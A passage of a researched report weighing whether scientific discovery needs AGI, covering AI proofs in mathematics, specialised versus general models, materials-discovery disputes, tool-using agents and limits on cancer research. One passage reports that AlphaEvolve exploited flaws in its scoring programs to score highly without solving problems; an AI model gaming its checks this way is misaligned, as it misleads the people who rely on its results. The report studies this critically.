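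A comparison of users with non-users can't fully separate the effects of AI from differences between the people who adopt it and those who don't. Ambitious scientists in data-rich fields may have started using it first, and would have published a lot anyway. The narrowing is also not very large. Still, it counts somewhat against the view that skilled researchers with narrow AI are enough, because that view relies on researchers to choose the questions, which the tools can't do. Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem select questions in the same way, but deliberately, and would have excluded gravity in 1910.

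### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory and that its Claude models had made a first discovery there. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, Claude agents read the literature on difficult problems and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test. For this discovery, 950 agents spent 21 hours on a library of millions of DNA sequences and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and that it resembled the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

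Some biologists were annoyed. One wrote in a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. The hard part is usually working out what the enzyme does and then making it do something useful. A group in Copenhagen raised a more serious objection, telling the New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

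If the Copenhagen group is right, people had already thought to ask this question, so it can't support the claim that some discoveries need AGI. The group's account could still show that the agents have good judgement, because from millions of sequences they picked out something that specialists had independently considered worth four years of work.

A student's discovery would be much less impressive if the professor had told the student about it. Findings shared with one copy of a model reach other copies or later models only if the company trains on the conversation or stores it somewhere the agents can look. Anthropic could help settle whether that happened by publishing what the agents had access to and how they narrowed down the candidates. MIT Technology Review accepts that the narrowing down is valuable in itself, whether or not it counts as a discovery.

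### What the Einstein test would measure

Hassabis co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, but in his interview with Manyika he said that AI systems didn't yet have the creativity to find the right hypothesis. He evidently doesn't think that producing good candidate hypotheses is enough.

In his 1910 test, a system trained on nothing later than that year has to come up with general relativity. As in the Imperial test, the examiners already know the answer, so they don't have to wait decades to check it. The two tests also share a weakness, because the examiners know the question too. If they ask the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they have told it which problem to work on, and in 1910 most physicists were working on something else. To test all three abilities, they would have to give the system the scientific literature available in 1910, let it decide what was worth explaining,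 and require it to commit to an answer. A system that produced a million theories of gravity, including Einstein's, without singling his out would have passed only the first part.

Testing a model trained only on text from before 1910 also poses practical problems. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. Far less text survives from before then than developers normally use to train a model, so the model might fail because it never learned to reason well rather than because it lacked some special creativity.

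It is also a very demanding test of a human-level system. Thousands of capable physicists were alive in 1910, with access to the same literature and no restrictions on their training, and nearly all of them would have failed. Hassabis and Manyika discuss a definition of AGI that would justify such a demanding test. Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive abilities that human minds have shown, including Einstein's. He would also want several successes before he considered a system a serious candidate, such as new physics, a conjecture that mathematicians found meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. Under the more modest definition used in this report, an AGI could fail all of these tests and still do most of what ordinary scientists do.

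For ordinary science, a more useful test would be to train models on everything published up to a certain year, then ask them which of the projects proposed that year to fund. Examiners could compare the models' choices with those of the funding committees, using what the projects went on to find. Nobody knows what the unfunded projects would have found, but a comparison among the funded ones would still show whether a model could beat experienced committees at judging which questions lead to useful findings.

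## What specialised and general systems have each discovered

The case for skilled researchers with narrow AI depends on specialised systems being the best tools for problems that people have set. This stopped being true in mathematics between 2024 and 2026, when general-purpose models caught up with specialised ones and then passed them. Specialised systems have kept their lead for longer in weather forecasting and parts of chemistry and biology.

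### From specialised provers to general-purpose models

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a fairly clean comparison of specialised and general systems because it has six new problems each year. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

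AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million maths problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove them, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaProof proposed each step, and Lean computed what remained to be proved. When the steps completed a proof, training made AlphaProof more likely to propose similar ones. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also trained for days on variations of each problem.

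AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Its language model suggests adding a point or line to the diagram, and a second program uses fixed rules to deduce everything that follows. If the required conclusion isn't among these deductions, the language model suggests another addition.

People had to translate the contest problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The two problems that neither system solved were in combinatorics.

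A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's general-purpose model, each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. Both reasoned at length in words, and Deep Think followed several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI said it had used general training methods rather than anything specific to the contest. Google had prepared its model slightly by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

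Specialised provers had improved too. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its Lean-based system had also solved five of the 2025 problems. At that point the general-purpose models weren't clearly better at writing proofs, but nobody had to translate the problems for them.

They improved very quickly after that. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. But the mathematicians who wrote these problems already knew the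 answers.

The problems that Paul Erdős left behind are a better test of discovery because many are still unsolved, but people can easily misjudge a result. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. The mathematician who keeps the list had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

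Later claims were better supported. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* reports that an agent combining a language model with Lean resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, in which a language model repeatedly writes proofs and Lean checks them, solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

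In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included solutions to two more Erdős problems. The company said its model had generated the arguments and staff had helped to write them up. It also claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The poor citation doesn't make the proofs wrong, but it means people had done more of the work than OpenAI had suggested.

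### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most famous result so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop describing the fluid. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that such a flow can do so if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important by any AI model to date, "by a significant margin", if it holds up.

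According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try their new model on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and other groups to prove the opposite. They also included some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity.

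Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They periodically collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others. The successful group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

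The Clay Mathematics Institute had picked the problem in 2000, and OpenAI's staff returned to it because of a rumour and decided when to concentrate on it. The agents carried out the work, including finding a route that mathematicians had failed to find for about 90 years. The rumour probably helped too, because knowing that a problem is within reach is a large part of knowing whether to work on it. Martin Hairer, a mathematician who later joined an independent panel on AI and mathematics, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

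The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively. OpenAI's rivals were therefore also using general-purpose models, but directing them much more closely.

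Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts the pair had put into Codex. The company first said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work. But it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been able to check this.

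The proof is probably correct. However, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Under its rules, a proof must be in print for two years and generally accepted before Clay considers a prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim.

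### The 722 manuscripts and what came after

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, in 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, so roughly 9% of its attempts led to a claimed result. OpenAI says that 63% of the 372 groups fully solve a problem and another 27% solve special cases.

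Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had done so. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

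Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This would be very useful, because readers can't tell from a list of successes which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

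It is less clear who chose these questions. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, citing the New York Times, says OpenAI's team assembled sets of unsolved problems to test its models after Olympiad problems became too easy. But several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

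If they are right, this would be much better evidence for the bystander's guess than the Navier–Stokes proof is, because the model would have generated good questions that no person had asked. But staff could instead have used software to collect obscure questions that people had already asked in thousands of papers. OpenAI has published its prompts for only ten of the results, and publishing the rest would probably show where the questions came from.

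Two later results have clearer origins. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, accepted the result on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released.

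The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". That supports the claim that many copies of a merely human-level researcher would speed up science. Witten expects the second half of the problem to take much longer because nobody has left similar work to build on.

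On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He published 17 million lines of Lean code and admits that he doesn't yet understand all of it.

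Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes the organisations that maintain Lean and its library as certifying both the statement and the proof a day later. The newspaper's other article says nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement, but the joint certificate is specific, so that article probably missed it. Alpöge also made a claim that day with Buckmaster about Navier–Stokes without an outside force, but outsiders can't yet fully check it because the pair haven't released a necessary data file.

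These results are strong evidence against the view that narrow AI is enough for every problem people can state clearly. But a general-purpose model's success does not by itself show that AGI was needed, and people were directing the model in most of these cases. A model that can prove a theorem about fluids might still be unable to run a laboratory or do many other kinds of work that AGI would have to do.

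### Where specialised models still lead

Mathematics suits general-purpose models unusually well. People have written down nearly everything they know about it, and a model can test its reasoning entirely on a computer. Weather forecasting, by contrast, has to start from measurements of the air, which are mostly numbers that no one has put into words.

GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, learned from four decades of reconstructed global weather. It starts from the two most recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the state twelve hours later, and repeats this up to fifteen days ahead. It adds random variation to produce many possible forecasts, which show how uncertain the weather is. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) compared GenCast with the leading conventional system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. GenCast was more accurate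 on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. When a chat model gives a weather forecast, it has usually looked up the output of a system like these.

*What can Large Language Models do in Chemistry?* (Guo et al., 2023) compared GPT-4 with Chemformer, a specialised model trained on molecules and reactions. Chemformer predicted the product of a reaction correctly about 94% of the time, and GPT-4 about 23%. In working backwards from a molecule to ingredients that could make it, Chemformer was right about 54% of the time and GPT-4 about 11%. However, GPT-4 is very old now, and a 2026 model would probably do much better.

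A more recent comparison suggests that training data matters more than whether a system started out specialised. In *TxGemma*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Google's general-purpose Gemma model further on data about drugs, such as which molecules are toxic, and compared it with the best specialised model for each of 66 tasks. TxGemma was better on 26, about equal on 24 and worse on 16. So a single model can replace most of the specialised ones if it is trained on their data.

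Training a general-purpose model on protein folding improved its reasoning on other subjects, according to preliminary research led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and described in The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. OpenAI is betting that the best way to build a model for any one task is to build one that can do every task. If this is right, specialised systems may lose their lead in biology as they did in mathematics, but two years of progress in mathematics is weak evidence about biology.

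AlphaFold is still a narrow system, although later versions use parts derived from the transformer, the design behind language models. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, thinks this shows the move towards more universal systems, but sharing parts with language models doesn't enable AlphaFold to do the same range of tasks.

Specialised training doesn't guarantee good results either. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested whether models trained on huge collections of cell data could predict the effects of disrupting particular genes. None of these narrow systems beat very simple methods, even though the question was well defined and there was plenty of data. One of the simple methods predicted the effect of disrupting a pair of genes by adding together the effects of disrupting each gene separately.

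Another advantage of narrow systems is that ordinary scientists can build them. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, told The Economist that she trained a supernova detector on her laptop with 15,000 examples. Only a few very rich companies can train a leading general-purpose model, so scientists who rely on one are subject to its owner's prices and rules.

### The dispute over new materials

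The best-known claims for narrow AI in materials science concern GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for finding stable crystals. Software first produces candidates, often by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy and discards those that look unstable. A slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checks the rest, and the network learns from the results. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures, and DeepMind put forward about 380,000 of these as the most stable.

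Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of GNoME's predicted crystals and found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many candidates were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. They also objected to calling something a material before anyone knows a use for it. DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the crystals. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict stability, but it doesn't show that the crystals are useful.

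The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make the predicted compounds. Its software proposed recipes based on the scientific literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning system analysed X-ray measurements of the products. When a recipe failed, the software tried another. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

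Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials the A-Lab reported making was new. The most common problem was disorder. GNoME-style predictions give each kind of atom its own place in the crystal, but in real compounds two similar metals often share the same places at random. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

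I find the critics more convincing on whether the materials were new, though the A-Lab did show that robots can carry out long series of syntheses without help. Both disputes began after a narrow system had done roughly what its builders asked. GNoME searched for low energy, and the A-Lab for X-ray patterns that matched its predictions. Chemists with wider knowledge noticed that neither objective was the same as finding a new and useful material. This supports the bystander's view that narrow systems need general intelligence to guide them, but in both cases that intelligence came from people.

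### Systems that write scientific programs

The bystander also thought that science might need AGI to know which specialised AIs to create. General-purpose models can now do much of the creating. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any result.
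2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and shows them, with their scores, to a Gemini language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program and scores it.
5. It saves promising programs in the database, including some that differ a lot from the current best, and returns to step 2.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. The obvious method takes 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a narrow DeepMind system built only to find such methods, had found one that takes 47, but it works only in a kind of arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. So the more general system produced a more widely useful result on the problem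 the narrow system was built to solve.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes another Google system. A scientist provides a task, some data and a way to score programs. A language model writes a program, and the system runs it and uses the score to choose which version to revise next. The versions form a tree. The system mostly extends the best branches but sometimes returns to neglected ones, in case the best has reached a dead end. It can also take ideas from published papers or prompt the model to combine two methods.

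For example, biologists often want to merge measurements of single cells from different laboratories, which means removing differences caused by equipment without removing real differences between cells. The system wrote 40 programs for this task that beat the best published method on an existing public leaderboard. The top one combined two existing methods and improved the score by 14%. The system also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

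Both systems need people to write the program that scores their answers, and this is hard to do well. Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it was very good at exploiting mistakes in the scoring program. For instance, if the program accepted approximate answers too generously, AlphaEvolve might find one that scored highly without solving the problem. The mathematicians then had to notice this and make the scoring stricter.

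With such systems, a biologist who can describe a good result may no longer need a team of programmers to build each new tool. But someone still has to choose the score for judging results. A general-purpose model could suggest one, and a scientist could check it much faster than she could write the whole program. Nobody could have written a useful score for theories of gravity in 1910, however.

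### General-purpose models that use narrow tools

A general-purpose model can also use existing specialised systems. It receives a description of each tool, writes a request in the right format, and reads the result before deciding what to do next. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to 18 such tools, including programs that plan reactions or check whether a chemical is dangerous. The combined system planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a robotic laboratory made them. Chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone, especially on harder tasks.

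*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a group of agents based on GPT-4o that chose their own tools. A researcher asked them to design proteins that would bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, instead of designing new ones from scratch. They then chose three specialised systems. A model trained on protein sequences suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would attach to the virus, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind.

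The GPT-4o agents produced 92 nanobody designs. In laboratory tests, two of these bound better to recent variants while still binding well to the original virus. The researcher wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but set the goal. The project used GPT-4o to decide to start from known nanobodies and AlphaFold to predict the protein structures, and neither system could have done the other's task.

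This mixed arrangement mostly supports the view that science can manage without AGI, because a system well short of AGI can decide which specialised tools to use, at least when the options are fairly well known. But the general-purpose model did work that a narrow system couldn't, and the most impressive results may increasingly need such a model. With only narrow AI, researchers would have to do without that work or connect the tools themselves.

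Aguirre's broader proposal could allow it, provided people kept control of the whole system. But combining safe parts doesn't necessarily produce a safe system. A protein predictor that runs only on request becomes part of a much more autonomous system when an agent can call it thousands of times without human approval. Jedlička says that the scientist's role in such research can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Defining the objective can take five minutes, but supervising thousands of steps properly might take longer than doing the research by hand.

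## Limits on science other than intelligence

Supporters of AGI and supporters of researchers with narrow AI both assume that better thinking would make science much faster. Some people doubt this and think the pace of science depends mostly on data, experiments, clinical trials, regulators and money. If they are right, both AGI and narrow AI would add less than their supporters expect, because reaching an answer sooner helps little when the next step still takes ten years.

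### Javorsky on what holds back cancer research

The argument is usually about cancer because tech executives often promise that AI will cure it. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that a lack of intelligence isn't what prevents a cure. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who has worked on clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, is now at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. She says that medical knowledge has grown exponentially and that there are already more brilliant scientists than medicine can use. Yet cancer mortality and the number of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year have hardly changed. She sees no reason to expect cures from superintelligence when so much extra knowledge has produced so few.

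A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself because the game has a short list of rules. Nobody has such a list for the human body, so researchers have to measure it, and Javorsky thinks they do this badly. Hospitals keep electronic records largely for billing. By her figure, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI trained on published papers learns the mistakes along with the facts. When the US government committed a billion dollars to AI supercomputers to fight cancer, Fortune (2025) likewise called data, rather than computing power, the real bottleneck.

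Regulation and money cause further delays. The FDA's framework for judging whether a drug works dates from 1962 and is based on the average benefit across patients, so a drug that works very well for 30% of them can fail its trial. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI, looked promising in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky blames the market, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance and so buy very few. But Halicin worked in mice, and Javorsky herself says that 97% of mouse cures fail in humans, which weakens the example.

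In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she also objects to treatments that bankrupt patients. That is a serious problem, but it limits who benefits from science more than it slows scientific progress.

The data don't support her two main trends well. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022. The number of deaths hasn't fallen, because there are more Americans and they are older. The FDA's drug centre approved about 24 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2009 and about 47 a year from 2015 to 2024. Approvals look flat only if the comparison starts in 1996, when the agency approved 53 while clearing a backlog.

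Her figure for the growth of knowledge is worse. She writes that by some estimates medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020, or increasing 32-fold every year. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her for its podcast, traces the figure to a 2011 paper, so it must have been a forecast. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor say the number of scientific papers doubles every 12 years.

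A weaker version of Javorsky's argument is still reasonable. Spending on research rose much faster than drug approvals, and a large part of the fall in death rates came from people smoking less, not from new drugs. Survival for some cancers has barely improved. Javorsky's father died of oesophageal cancer, and she found that five-year survival for the disease went from 20% around the time of his diagnosis to 21.9% fourteen years later. Progress has been slow for the effort involved, but it hasn't stopped, and the slow pace doesn't show that extra knowledge makes no difference.

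### What she would build, and what Marcus would add

Javorsky's roadmap starts with funding for AI tools that already help, such as those that find drug targets, predict toxicity or spot early cancer in blood and scans. She would then build a national cancer database that links patients' genomes and scans to their health outcomes, and run trials that compare several drugs and adapt as results come in. She also wants to cut the cost of CAR-T, a treatment that re-engineers immune cells to attack cancer, from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000.

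The last step addresses ten obstacles. For example, laboratories would get credit for recording failed experiments, and insurers would pay for a drug according to whether patients stay in remission. The FDA would approve drugs conditionally and withdraw them quickly if later trials disappoint. She calls surrogate biomarkers the "highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". These are measurements, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that show early whether a treatment will work in the long run.

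Several of these are research problems as much as reforms, because finding a good biomarker or a better substitute for mice takes ideas. Javorsky wants experts to use current AI for such work, so she is best read as claiming that we don't need superintelligence, not that intelligence doesn't matter.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, agrees with most of this but thinks she underrates better algorithms. In *F Cancer*, he points out that many drugs probably fail because they help only some patients, and nobody understands biology well enough to tell which patients. He expects beating cancer to take both the reforms she wants and "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. In the near term, he thinks AI will help most by giving people better tools. His view seems more accurate than the claim that intelligence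 isn't a bottleneck at all, because working out which patients a drug helps takes both better data and better reasoning about it.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Javorsky attacks a forecast from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei predicts that AI will achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take the next 50 to 100. He has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is well beyond an AGI as capable as an ordinary person.

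Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask the same thing about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five things that can run short instead:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the last one has finished.
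- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow very quickly. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately buys only about ten more days of prediction.
- **People.** Laws, habits and institutions can be inefficient and still be hard to change.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

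Javorsky could agree with nearly all of this, but disagrees with Amodei about what happens next. Amodei thinks that intelligence gradually "routes around" the other limits, though never completely. For example, a biologist who can't speed up an animal experiment might invent a laboratory test that replaces it.

This is also why Amodei objects to treating AI as a way to analyse data. Biologists often say that if the data are bad, the analysis will be too. He imagines a virtual biologist that decides which experiments to run, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new instruments and methods. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as CRISPR or genome sequencing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The possible inventions he lists include better specialised tools like AlphaFold,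 much as the bystander on LessWrong suggested.

His forecast requires more than that, though. Suppose these discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its current pace. Biology would move 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress would take about 18 years. To fit it into ten years, the other half would have to speed up too, and much of it is routine experiments and trials. His hope of cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more also exceeds what the trend he cites would deliver. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over a century. At the 1.3% a year they have averaged since 1991, the drop would be nearly three quarters.

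Amodei argues that more intelligence would greatly speed up discovery. His evidence is that very few people make the major discoveries in biology, often the same people more than once, and that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. However, they spent some of those years waiting for data. They didn't have enough virus genomes until 2005 to see that the DNA between CRISPR's repeated sequences often came from viruses. Famous laboratories also attract more money and better students, which would help the same people make several discoveries even if talent mattered less than he thinks.

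If he is right about talent, his argument gives little reason to expect much from an AGI of ordinary ability. Many capable biologists could have read about CRISPR in those 25 years without seeing how to use it.

### Whether intelligence can remove the other limits

Javorsky ranks surrogate biomarkers first among the things that would help, and Amodei similarly guesses that research on ageing most needs reliable biomarkers of ageing. They disagree about whether a much smarter AI would get us such biomarkers much sooner.

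A hypothetical drug might be given to healthy people at fifty to prevent Alzheimer's disease at seventy. An AI might find within a week that a protein in the blood predicts the disease. If someone froze blood samples decades ago, the AI could check this prediction straight away, but the samples would show only that the protein and the disease are correlated. To learn whether lowering the protein prevents the disease, researchers would have to lower it in people and wait to see whether they develop Alzheimer's.

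A drug that slows tumour growth may not help patients live longer. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Further trials didn't show that patients lived longer, and the agency revoked that approval in 2011.

After researchers validate a biomarker, every later trial of similar treatments can use it, so they only have to wait once. That makes Amodei's argument plausible over several decades, but much less so over five to ten years.

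Javorsky goes too far when she writes that biological truth "cannot be computed" and can only be measured. She says that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with chips covering the Earth. AlphaFold avoided a similar problem by learning from measured structures instead of simulating each step of folding. Those measurements were essential, but the AI used them to predict more than a thousand other structures for each one measured.

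Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. Suppose 20% of patients recover without a drug. A trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group to have a good chance of showing that the drug raises this to 25%, but fewer than 30 if the drug raises it to 60%. He adds that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. Javorsky replies that COVID runs its course in two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades. A trial of a better drug needs fewer patients, but researchers still have to wait for a slow disease to develop.

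A virtual biologist would also need skilled hands to carry out its experiments. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with help from mid-2025 language models or with only the internet. Completion rates did not differ significantly (5.2% with the models and 6.6% with only the internet). Those models therefore didn't supply the hands-on skill the work needed, though newer ones might do better.

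### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

*AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the FDA hadn't fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. It also cites a count, presented at a cancer conference that year, of 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but only eight had completed Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works.

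ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically, but only about 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which is normal for the industry. If these rates held, about 34% of AI-discovered drugs would get through both phases, compared with 20% of other drugs. That would be a useful improvement, but the 40% is uncertain because very few of these molecules have finished Phase 2.

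The pattern makes sense if AI is better at execution than at choosing questions. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic and more likely to reach its target. But Phase 2 trials also test whether hitting that target affects the disease, and improving the molecule can't make up for a badly chosen target.

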